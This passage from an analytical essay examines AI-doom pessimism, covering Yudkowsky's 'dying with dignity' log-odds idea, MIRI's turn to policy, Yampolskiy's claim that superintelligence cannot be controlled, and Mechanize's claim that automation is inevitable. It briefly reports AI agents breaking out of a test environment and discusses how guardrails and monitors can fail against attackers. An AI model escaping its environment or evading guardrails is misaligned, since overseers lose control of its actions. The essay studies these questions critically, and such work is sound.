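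Until then he had also argued, as people still do, that a project which slows down for safety will lose to projects that don't. Looking back, he suspected that people who say this find it easier to imagine losing to a rival than killing everyone by mistake. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he traced the change to the moment he grasped the general idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the world towards particular outcomes. Such a process can be very powerful without steering towards anything people value.

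Yudkowsky's new view went against his hopes, his standing and the purpose of his institute, so it is hard to explain as believing what suited him. However, the evidence is his own account, written about six years later, and a story about overcoming one's own bias makes the teller look good. He also warned that he wasn't sure of the order of events and that people who were there had already corrected him once.

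His motives had also changed by 2022. He had spent two decades warning about AI, and his reputation depended on the danger being real. Saying that AI was safe would have hurt him about as much as saying it was dangerous had in 2002. So the early reversal is good evidence that he could change his mind against his own interests, but weaker evidence that he was still doing so 20 years later.

Critics have instead taken the same history as a reason to question Yudkowsky's current judgement. When he published his account, a reader asked how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later forum post, questioned how much weight others should give to his estimates. Its author afterwards conceded that the overall claim about deference needed to be either defended more explicitly or dropped.

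### Measuring survival in bits

MIRI spent most of the 2010s on technical research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky went further on 1 April 2022, in a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The title and a closing passage were jokes, and the passage let worried readers treat the whole post as an April Fools' joke. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the rest was sincere.

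In the post, Yudkowsky said that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He thought that if the more careful companies held back, a less careful one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Not everyone at MIRI was as gloomy. The same colleague had surveyed its researchers about a year earlier, and the five who replied put the chance of a very bad outcome at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

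Someone who thinks humanity's chance of survival is almost zero has a problem with motivation, because doubling that chance still leaves it almost zero. Deciding that some plan will probably work could cheer them up, but it would be motivated reasoning. Yudkowsky suggested that people keep the belief and change their goal to helping humanity die with more dignity. He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival.

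The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Taking the logarithm to base 2 gives a score in bits:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds exactly one bit, wherever humanity starts.

| Change in the chance of survival | Odds before | Odds after | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
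| 1% to 2% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 49 | 1 | about 1 |
| 50% to 67% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 17 | about 1 |
| 98% to 99% | 49 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 1 | about 1 |

So moving from 1% to 2% earns as much dignity as moving from 50% to 67%. One reason to count this way is that contributions can build on each other. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and seven projects each double the odds. The chance rises to about 2%, then 4%, 7%, 14%, 24%, 39% and finally 56%. The first three projects add only about six percentage points and might look pointless, while the last three add more than 40. But the last three would have achieved far less without the first three. Yudkowsky told his readers not to expect this outcome, though. He thought a handful of projects would add a few bits and everyone would then die.

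Log odds are a poor guide to whether someone should work on AI at all. A donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets should care about the number of lives saved, which depends on how many percentage points the donation adds to the chance of survival. One bit of log odds, which doubles the odds, adds about 17 times as many percentage points at 50% as at 1%. Yudkowsky seemed to accept this. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival looked roughly as likely as not, because effort mattered most then, and that he was now trying a little less hard.

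Log odds and percentage points always rank two certain improvements in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%, and a desperate scheme would raise it to 5% or cut it to 0.1%, with equal probability. On average the scheme raises the chance of survival to about 2.5%, but it lowers the average log odds by about half a bit. People who aim for dignity will therefore avoid some gambles that would be worth taking if they cared only about survival.

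Yudkowsky distrusted desperate schemes mainly because he thought they wouldn't work. He argued that people who can't bear bad news start to assume it's false, on the grounds that if it's true, everyone is dead anyway. They usually do this more than once. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being right, is planning for a world with less than a 1% chance of being real. He wanted people to keep paying attention to the actual situation so that they could take advantage of any unexpected good news.

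### From research to warnings

In 2024, MIRI reported that politicians and the public were taking the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected. It said in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. It prioritized policy and public communication over research. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments intervened internationally to suspend frontier research.

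In 2022, Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen to the warnings in the end. When people did start to listen, MIRI admitted its surprise, called the situation slightly less bleak and changed its strategy. This is useful evidence about motive, because an organization attached to despair could have explained the good news away.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore stop anyone from building it. The prediction is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so nobody could test it if governments took the advice. Their claim is also narrower than an impossibility claim such as Roman Yampolskiy's, because it concerns present methods and knowledge.

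MIRI's leaders still hold some of their founder's early hopes. In its 2024 strategy, the institute said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, so they have a reason to want their warnings to be wrong. But MIRI also has a financial interest in those warnings. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI representative cited the book as some evidence that the institute could succeed at unfamiliar work.

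### How giving up can seem justified

Critics of this pessimism worry that it will be self-fulfilling because people will stop trying. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that humanity has a 2% chance of success if people make little effort and a 12% chance if they make a full effort. The pessimists agree about the 2% but think a full effort would only raise it to 2.5%.

| | Chance of success with little effort | Chance of success with full effort |
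|---|---|---|
| What is true | 2% | 12% |
| What the pessimists believe | 2% | 2.5% |

The pessimists decide that half a percentage point isn't worth their careers, so they stop. Their decision lowers humanity's chance of success by ten percentage points. The effort then very probably fails, and they feel vindicated. But once people have stopped trying, the chance of failure is 98% whether a full effort would have had a 12% or a 2.5% chance of success. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the failure is no evidence of who was right. Even a failure after full effort would be weak evidence, since its probability would have been 88% if the optimists were right and 97.5% if the pessimists were.

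Counting in bits only partly solves this problem. It helps people who would otherwise give up because the chance of success is already low. The pessimists in the model, however, underestimate how much their work would help. They think a full effort is worth about a third of a bit, when it is worth about 2.7 bits. If they could do something else that they thought would add half a bit, they would still wrongly choose it.

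It's hard to say how often this has happened. Yudkowsky wrote that he had burned himself out to some degree. One reader said the post had brought them to tears, and another said it had finally persuaded them to try to solve alignment. In a later discussion, one participant described an acquaintance who had planned to work on alignment, took on far too much and had a complete breakdown. Another participant had been working as hard as possible since 2015, and expected to work about as hard if advanced AI were five years closer or 15 years further away.

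MIRI is the clearest case of people changing course, but it didn't stop trying. Its leaders moved their effort from research to policy because they thought policy now had a better chance of succeeding. Whether this was a mistake depends on how well each kind of work would have gone. One staff member publicly disagreed, arguing that MIRI had more to contribute through research in the long run.

These stories don't show whether pessimism reduces the total amount of safety work. People who have left the field are less likely to comment on its forums, and exhaustion may cause pessimism rather than result from it. It would be better to record researchers' p(doom) and their estimates of how much their work helps, then follow them for several years to see who leaves. The estimate of how much their work helps matters more in this model, but people seldom publish it.

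### Playing to win at long odds

Some people who shared Yudkowsky's concern thought his advice would put others off. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximize its log odds of survival. He objected to the phrase "dying with dignity" because it usually describes a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred an idea from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, that a player who is badly behind should work out which unlikely cards could still win the game, then play as though one of them might come.

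Ladish believed that this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's under a more motivating name. He admitted the risk that a player who wants a winning card may persuade himself that a useless one will win. He answered that people who can't see a way to win should spend their time looking for one. Which name works better probably depends on the person.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, disagreed about the odds themselves. In "Success without dignity" (2023), he gave people a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on AI risk hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He still saw a need for more work, because he thought the outcome was very uncertain, which is when extra work does the most good. If the chance of success is 30%, for example, doubling the odds raises it to 46%.

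Karnofsky's hopeful story begins with developers building roughly human-level AI that is safe. Alignment may turn out to be easy at that level, or fairly simple precautions may be enough, such as training some AI systems to look for signs of danger in others. Safe systems could then do much of the work of studying and containing more dangerous ones, or help produce a demonstration of danger so convincing that governments act. Karnofsky acknowledged that the story was vague and that others might call it wishful.

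Karnofsky considered three common objections: that AI might race past human level too quickly, that even human-level systems might have dangerous ambitions, and that a few hostile systems might do enormous damage despite being outnumbered. He thought each was less than 50% likely to be right. If each had a 40% chance, they were independent, and any one was enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all three would be only about 22%. That is consistent with his claim, but it would not make AI safe by default.

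Karnofsky also suspected a motive for believing that only a miracle can help, since the belief gives people an excuse to concentrate on brilliant research and avoid tedious matters such as public relations. He disliked making the accusation, but thought it too obvious to leave out. MIRI's later behaviour counts against it, at least for the institute's leaders. Within a year they had made communication and policy their main work. They said they did this because the public had become more receptive, which is what one would expect if they had earlier avoided such work because they thought it wouldn't succeed.

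### A date for reconsidering

"Consider chilling out in 2028", a forum post from mid-2025, suggested that some people who fear AI may be carrying distress from very early childhood, before they had words for it. In this account, they experience the distress as a fact about the world and try to get a response to it by convincing others how terrible things are. The danger could seem to grow every year without getting any closer. The post allowed that AI might also be a real danger, since someone can use a real problem to express an unrelated pain.

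The author admitted that this explanation is hard to test, and so proposed a check in 2028. If that year felt basically the same as 2025 but people were still saying that doom was imminent, the community should stop and consider whether its dread came from within. The author chose 2028 partly because the *AI 2027* forecast could be compared with actual events by then.

Setting a date in advance is a good idea, but this test would provide little evidence. A commenter estimated that about 80% of recorded forecasts placed the crucial events later than 2028. Suppose an honest pessimist gives a 15% chance that AI will have changed the world unmistakably by January 2028. The chance of seeing no such change is then 85% if she is right, and perhaps 100% if her fear is purely internal. Someone who initially thought these two explanations equally likely should, after seeing no such change, raise the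 probability of the internal one only from 50% to 54%. The test also lacks a definition of "basically the same". After the escapes and calls for a slowdown in 2026, people could easily disagree about whether its condition had been met.

Other replies addressed motive more directly. An *AI 2027* author said that he had sincerely believed in the short timeline and that his estimate had since lengthened by about a year, which was a psychological relief. Someone who needed doom to be near would presumably have resisted that change. A commenter who described themselves as more traumatized than most of the community expected AI to take much longer than most members did. Another pointed out that even if the forecasts were biased, nothing showed that early trauma was the cause.

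The most useful suggestion was to measure people's mood. Researchers could check whether it worsens after people become convinced of the danger, and whether those who take up exercise or meditation become less convinced as they feel better. Assigning the exercise at random would come close to varying the motive while keeping the evidence about AI the same, as Engelmann and colleagues did with electric shocks. A drop in p(doom) would then suggest that mood had been affecting people's judgement, though not that the lower estimate was correct.

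### Earlier predictions of the end

Pessimism about AI also has older precedents. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that Western societies have expected technology to destroy them since the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization from the air. Later generations feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, resource depletion and global warming.

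Landau-Taylor thinks these fears spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe a process that would end civilization if it went far enough. Some then vividly describe it happening soon, with careful caveats that journalists and activists drop. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument. He believes the case for AI doom contains the same unjustified leap from "possible" to "soon", although he notes that Yudkowsky avoids giving dates.

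This is a good reason to be suspicious of vivid scenarios and short deadlines, but the record of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. If a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be around to write about it, so any list of past predictions will consist entirely of failures, however great the danger was. The absence of smaller disasters, such as a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions, is informative because people would have survived to record them.

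Some of the warnings may also have been self-defeating. Palladium counts smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer among the problems that industrial societies solved, but part of the solution was regulation that governments introduced after people had raised the alarm.

Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, traces the idea back much further. The Roman Stoics believed that worlds regularly ended in catastrophe, so scientific visions of doom don't have to come from Christianity. In the 18th century, astronomers worried that the solar system might be unstable, and their work on the problem produced new mathematics and a fairly reassuring answer. Schliesser knows the history of apocalyptic thinking well but is still worried about AI, and he doubts that any likely discovery could provide similar comfort. He thinks AI systems will very probably begin to improve themselves,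 and that people won't be able to follow what they are doing in time to catch a threat.

Optimism has much the same origins. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes an old dream that technology will mend a broken world and free the mind from the body. The young Yudkowsky shared much of that dream. Resembling a religious hope isn't enough to discredit a belief, because otherwise it would discredit both his 1997 views and his 2022 views, which can't both be false in every respect. A belief's origins may help explain why it spreads, but people have to examine the arguments to find out whether it is true. Landau-Taylor agrees that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits.

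Apocalyptic language may also do harm whether or not it's accurate. In 2026, after an attack on the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, people argued about whether such language had contributed. Campaign groups condemned the attack. Yudkowsky had considered in 2022 whether frank talk of doom might drive some people to desperate acts, but he decided to speak frankly anyway and told his readers that unethical schemes wouldn't save the world. Ladish likewise warned that his advice to aim for unlikely wins did not license violence, since most violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. Nobody could show that the language contributed without evidence of what the attacker had read and would have done otherwise, and even that evidence wouldn't settle whether the warnings were true.

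## Roman Yampolskiy and the claim that AI cannot be controlled

Yudkowsky expects people to fail to control superintelligence in practice, but Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks they would fail even with unlimited time and money. Yampolskiy (2020) argued in *On Controllability of AI* that no safe design for superintelligence exists. He later made the case in a book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. He often puts the chance of extinction above 99%.

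### What he means by control

Computer scientists usually check that a problem can be solved before they spend much effort on it. Yampolskiy complained that nobody had done this for controlling AI, by which he meant people remaining safely in charge while benefiting from an intelligence superior to their own. He considered the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He granted that simple systems are different, since anyone can verify a program that only plays noughts and crosses.

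He distinguished four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order, and stops at a gym because it judges that the passenger needs exercise |

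Yampolskiy argued that none of these gives people both complete control and complete safety, writing that "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." People give foolish and malicious orders, so a car that obeys every order is dangerous. A car that makes all the decisions may protect its passenger, but the passenger no longer controls it. The other two kinds trade some control for some safety.

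He also offered a short proof that explicit control is impossible. If someone orders an obedient AI to disobey, it breaks the order whatever it does. The proof works, but it only shows that no machine can carry out every order, since some orders contradict themselves. A machine that answered the order to disobey with an error message would endanger no one. The broader trade-off is a matter of degree, because a car could follow nearly all its passenger's orders and still refuse to drive off a cliff. Yampolskiy himself acknowledged that a system with an intermediate amount of autonomy could be very useful and carry "only a limited degree of risk".

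Yampolskiy also argues by contradiction that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could predict all its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, but by definition no person is. This only rules out predicting every specific action. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but she can predict that she will lose. Safety depends on predictions about outcomes, such as that a system will never do certain things, and the proof doesn't settle whether people could make them.

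In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) claimed that advanced AI couldn't accurately explain some of its decisions, and that people wouldn't understand some of the explanations it could give. This is plausible, since a complete account of one decision might contain billions of numbers, and any readable summary would leave something out. People can sometimes check an answer without knowing how a machine found it. If a machine reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can do the multiplication. But many answers are harder to check. Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that people can test a flight-booking tool for predictable mistakes, such as choosing a flight that leaves too late, but can't do the same for a system that invents new physics.

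### What the theorems rule out

Yampolskiy and others also draw on two theorems about computer programs. The older one concerns the halting problem, the task of working out whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program.

If someone had such a procedure, they could use it to write a contrary program. This program reads the text of any program and uses the procedure to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. The contrary program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the procedure predicts. The procedure's answer is therefore wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

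Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single procedure can determine for every program whether it behaves that way.

Suppose a company sells a checker that it says can tell whether any program will ever delete a user's files. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P without access to the files, then deletes them if P stops. The new program deletes the files only if P stops, so the checker would also solve the halting problem for every P, which Turing proved impossible. Yampolskiy quotes a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that uses the same method with harm to humans in place of deleted files, and he notes that it covers only arbitrary programs.

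The restriction to arbitrary programs is important, because programmers can choose to write programs that are easy to check.

| Program | Can anyone tell whether it deletes the files? |
|---|---|
| Run P, then delete the files | Sometimes, but no method works for every P |
| Run P for at most 1,000 steps, and delete the files if P has stopped by then | Yes, by running P for 1,000 steps on another machine |
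| Add up ten numbers, print the total and stop | Yes, because it has no instruction to delete anything |

A checker can also be useful without being complete. It could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject all the others, including some harmless ones. Engineers have proved important properties of a whole operating-system kernel, the core program that manages a computer. So Rice's theorem rules out a device that correctly sorts every possible AI into safe and unsafe, but it doesn't rule out a safe superintelligence. This is only limited reassurance, because the engineers could state exactly what their kernel was supposed to do. Nobody has an exact definition of "safe for humanity", and developers train today's AI systems instead of writing them line by line.

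Yampolskiy accepted that researchers could in theory design an AI with safety properties they had chosen, but argued that they probably wouldn't build AI first. A leading machine-learning conference drew about 10,000 people, and its safety workshop drew at most 100, or 1%. Even if the safety researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would do 1,000 of 10,900 units of work, which gives them about a 9% chance of being first. He concluded that there was a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

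These are rough guesses about the AI industry in 2020, and even developers who ignore safety don't write programs at random. The argument has also shifted from a claim about every possible design to one that depends on who is likely to build the first system, which makes it a practical pessimism much like Yudkowsky's. Hiring more safety researchers or passing a law could reduce the 91%, but neither could change a mathematical impossibility.

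### A newer result about guardrails

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) applied the same mathematics to language models in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. Companies place guardrails around these models to inspect each output and block whatever a policy forbids. A perfect guardrail would block every forbidden output and let every permitted one through.

Their main theorem assumes that the model can produce every finite string of characters. A perfect guardrail then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always tell whether an output breaks the policy. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but by Rice's theorem, a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not.

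A perfect guardrail would be a procedure for deciding the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have one. Every guardrail for such a policy must also make infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, someone could list and correct them to produce a perfect guardrail. A guardrail that never lets a forbidden output through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

Real models have a maximum output length, so they don't meet the assumption. With a length limit, the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guardrail exists in principle, although no general method can construct one for every limit. Even a guardrail that makes infinitely many mistakes may very rarely make one in use. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some guardrail blocks everything forbidden while wrongly blocking fewer than, say, one output in a million. They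 add that a low average error rate gives little protection against an attacker who looks for the mistakes.

They also describe a partial workaround. No checker can always predict whether a program will delete the files, but a monitor that watches the program run can stop it when it tries. Such a monitor can be perfect if people can list the harmful actions in advance and the monitor can see and block every action. Yampolskiy would probably deny that people could write the list. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he said that squirrels trying to imagine how to kill humans would never think of the methods humans could use, and that people are in the same position with superintelligence. This is a serious objection to relying on monitors, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

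### From no guarantee to 99%

People often conflate three claims about AI: that nobody can guarantee perfect safety, that nobody can make superintelligence acceptably safe, and, most extreme, that catastrophe is nearly certain.

The claim that AI safety can't be perfectly guaranteed is the easiest to defend. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that some colleagues find it too obvious to discuss, since no software is perfectly safe. He thinks it matters more for AI because someone whose account is hacked can choose a new password, but humanity can't recover from extinction. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", meaning that the most complex software ever written would have to work the first time and then run without a bug for a century or more.

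Whether small risks add up to near-certain failure depends on how they change over time. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 90%. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 82%. Yampolskiy expects the danger to grow as systems become more capable, while optimists such as Pope and Belrose expect each generation of AI to help control the next. Rice's theorem doesn't settle this disagreement. Nobody has found a law for AI comparable to the conservation of energy, which lets a physicist reject any perpetual motion machine without looking at its design.

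Most people would still consider an 18% chance of extinction far too high. No theorem can settle how much risk is acceptable, because that is a question of values. Yampolskiy's practical evidence is more relevant. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that, as far as he knew, users had managed to push every large language model into doing something its developers didn't intend, and that he knew of no prototype of a safety method that would work on superintelligence. That is a good reason to think present methods are inadequate, though it doesn't show that better ones are impossible.

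Catastrophe is nearly certain only if it is nearly certain that somebody will build superintelligence, that people will lose control of it, and that the loss will end in disaster. Yampolskiy wrote that losing control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", and he has described futures in which people live safely but decide nothing, like animals in a zoo. To use invented figures, if there were a 90% chance of somebody building superintelligence this century, a 95% chance of people then losing control, and an 80% chance of this killing everyone, the chance of all three would be about 68%, which is terrifying but well below 99%.

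In Digital Disruption's interview *Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy defended a figure of 99.99% by arguing that superintelligence seems only a few years away and nobody knows how to control it. He said he could be wrong if his proofs contain a mistake or if people decide not to build superintelligence. The figure is justified only if the combined probability of these two possibilities is at most one in 10,000, but published arguments surely turn out to be mistaken more often than that.

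In September 2026 he explained the number differently, telling The Great Simplification that 99% "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence" and that the exact number of nines had no particular meaning. On this reading, the figure describes what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, so it is misleading to compare it with estimates from people who also allow for the chance that nobody will.

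### Whose interests the claim serves

An impossibility result could appeal to someone who wants an excuse to abandon a hard problem or who already favours a ban, while a researcher who has spent a career on the problem could protect themselves by refusing to consider it. Amer and colleagues, who cite Kunda's review, warn that people can use such a theorem to support a ban it doesn't justify, or dismiss it because it is inconvenient. They add that research on motivated reasoning doesn't prove that any particular person is acting in bad faith.

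Yampolskiy says he worked on AI safety for almost a decade before concluding that control was impossible. He has continued the work since, and in the 2020 paper he told other researchers not to give up either and called for more funding. He also acknowledged that Elon Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Effective Altruism Ventures had partly funded his safety work. In 2020 he suggested considering limited moratoriums and partial bans, but by 2026 he wanted a permanent ban on general superintelligence. This shift is consistent with an honest change of mind, though he may have privately preferred a ban earlier. His reputation now depends on the claim that control is impossible, but any effect of this on his reasoning is conjecture.

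Uneven scrutiny is easier to document. Yampolskiy asks people who think AI can be controlled to prove it, ideally with a working method. Yet he supports his own view partly with quotations from many fields, and he admits he was "forced to cherry-pick" them. Some are about results that have little to do with control, such as theorems showing that no ranking of possible populations can satisfy all of people's moral intuitions.

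He also counts events as confirmation too readily. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026, he told The Great Simplification that this showed his 2012 predictions about escapes were "spot on". The breakout did support those predictions, but someone who thinks control is difficult but possible would also have expected escapes, so it is little evidence that control is impossible. Yampolskiy predicts that every safety mechanism will eventually fail but gives no deadline, so a mechanism that works for 50 years wouldn't prove him wrong. He does say that a mathematical proof that safe AI is possible, at least in theory, would do so.

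His accusations against other researchers have less support. He told The Great Simplification that experts tend to ask for more time and grant money, and that some people are paid very well to keep working on the problem. These are possible motives, but he offered no evidence that they had changed anyone's judgement. Christiano, one of the optimists AI Impacts interviewed, has said that even a proof of impossibility would help, because it would make it easier for people to agree not to build dangerous systems. A researcher mainly protecting his career would be unlikely to say this.

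A selection effect may explain much of the disagreement. Yampolskiy reports that most researchers who worry about AI safety think the control problem is solvable. People seldom devote their careers to a problem they consider unsolvable, so this majority would probably exist even if everyone had reasoned perfectly. Its existence is therefore equally weak evidence that a solution exists and that these researchers are fooling themselves.

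### Deciding not to build it

The host of Digital Disruption introduced Yampolskiy as someone who believes nothing can stop AI from killing everyone. But in the interview, Yampolskiy said he hoped self-interest would stop people from building superintelligence, since nobody who built it would benefit. He would keep narrow AI, such as a system that only predicts how proteins fold, and thinks it could provide most of the economic and scientific gains. He doesn't expect a company to achieve much by stopping alone, because others would replace it. He wants the United States and China to press all the leading companies to stop together.

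His forecast could therefore be self-defeating if governments believed it and enforced a ban. Yampolskiy noted in 2020 that pessimism might instead discourage safety researchers and divert money from their work, and argued that people can still make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. This argument is sensible, but it contradicts his statement in the same paper that with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety".

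A permanent ban would face a similar difficulty. It would have to hold in every country for as long as people could build powerful computers, and Yampolskiy admitted to Digital Disruption that sufficiently advanced narrow systems might develop more general abilities. Nobody can guarantee that a ban would never fail, so by his own standard it would be another perpetual safety machine. He could reasonably answer that a ban is still less likely to fail than an attempt at control. That may well be true, but to defend it he would have to estimate how likely each is to fail, because an impossibility proof doesn't show which imperfect option is safer.

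## The claim that the future of AI is already decided

Yampolskiy thinks people can't control superintelligence but can still decide not to build it. The founders of Mechanize, a San Francisco company that aims to automate all work, say nobody has that choice. Their essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream flowing down into a valley. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but these only delay the water.

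Mechanize applied the claim to its own choice between building AI agents that take over whole jobs and building tools that help people do those jobs. The company called this a false choice, because agents would be so useful that somebody would build them anyway. It argued that it could decide only whether to speed up the change or wait for others to make it.

### Inventions that arrive twice

Their first argument is that people discover technologies more than they choose them. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so inventions come in a rough order, which the founders call the tech tree. Strategy games made the idea popular. According to Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, Sid Meier built the tree in his game *Civilization* after cursory research and meant to replace it later.

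Once the discoveries an invention depends on have been made, somebody soon invents it. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole societies also develop in similar ways. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, taxes and professional armies, much like the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. The founders also quote Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", on how common it is for scientists to repeat each other's discoveries.

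Their second argument is that competition removes the option to refuse a technology. If it brings a quick and overwhelming advantage, anyone who goes without it falls behind. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The founders expect AI to raise productivity in nearly every kind of work, so they think the pressure to adopt it will be even stronger.

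The repeated inventions show that no single inventor was necessary. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had Gray's telephone. This is a reason to doubt that an engineer can stop automation by resigning. But Bell and Gray were acting separately, and nobody was trying to stop either of them, so their case provides little evidence about what happens when governments or companies agree to hold back.

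History also gives a biased sample, because there is almost no record of the technologies that people could have developed but didn't. If people develop 60 out of 100 possible technologies, a historian who studies only those 60 will find that all of them were developed.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago collected some of the missing cases. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although people could have pushed carts by hand. The Romans made a very durable concrete that nobody could reproduce for nearly two thousand years. A defender of inevitability can answer that wheels and concrete did reach everyone in the end. Drago objects that no evidence could then count against the claim, because its defenders can call any missing technology late.

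The main disagreement here is probably about how much a delay matters. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a powerful technology, though not to forgo it entirely. A delay could be enough for safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that even one or two extra years of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose researchers need eight years to make a technology safe, and competition would deliver it in five. A three-year delay would then prevent the disaster, even if the technology's arrival was inevitable. One of the company's critics accepts that full automation is coming, but thinks people can still control how fast it comes and who benefits.

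### Technologies that people slowed or refused

Both sides also argue from cases in which people tried to steer a technology.

| Technology | What people did | Why AI may be different |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Regulators nearly ended its growth in the United States | Coal, oil and gas did the same job at a similar cost |
| Human cloning | Countries stopped it worldwide | Any competitive advantage would take decades to appear |
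| Strong encryption | The US government restricted it in the 1990s and gave up within about five years | Anyone can copy encryption software, while the largest AI models need huge numbers of chips |
| Renewable energy | Governments subsidised it long before it could compete | A safer substitute for full automation might not exist |

None of these cases is a close match for AI. The founders are right that people find it easier to refuse a technology when a substitute is available or when they lose little by waiting. Cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation, so we can learn little from it about resisting something that would make a country richer within a few years. The encryption case is weak evidence in the other direction, since a government can count data centres more easily than copied files.

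Nuclear weapons are the founders' best example, but they support a weaker conclusion than the founders draw. Most countries have never built them, and no country has used one in war since 1945. A critic of the essay pointed to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. His decision didn't change which weapons existed, but it may have prevented a nuclear war that could have killed hundreds of millions of people, which is closer to what people worried about AI want to achieve.

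Drago also noticed that the founders' claim narrows as the essay goes on, from technologies in general to those that offer a decisive advantage. If historians decide which advantages were decisive only after seeing which technologies spread, the claim will fit any history. The founders avoid part of this problem by naming full automation in advance as a case that will confirm their view, but they give no date by which it should have happened.

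Another critic thought the past might be a poor guide to what people can do together. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, accepted that humanity isn't well coordinated now, but said this could change, and that a civilization able to act on shared intentions could choose its path. Nobody knows whether people will get that much better at cooperating, but several of the founders' examples, such as the Catholic monarchs who tried to license the printing press, predate any attempt to regulate a technology by international treaty.

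### What the company gains from being believed

Mechanize sells simulated workplaces, tests and other products that AI companies need to train replacements for workers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible'* reports that Besiroglu has said he wants a fully automated economy "as fast as possible". The October essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". The company therefore benefits if engineers believe automation will come whether or not they help.

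Drago thinks this explains the essay. He argues that Mechanize needs recruits who feel blameless, and skilled AI researchers are so scarce that Meta reportedly offered one more than a billion dollars. He calls the attitude technocalvinism, after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. He adds that if the founders really thought automation was inevitable, they wouldn't need to work for it. That doesn't follow, because they think its timing is still open and may want to bring it about sooner, or to profit from it. Drago is a founder too, and he hopes to attract the same engineers to build AI that helps workers keep their jobs.

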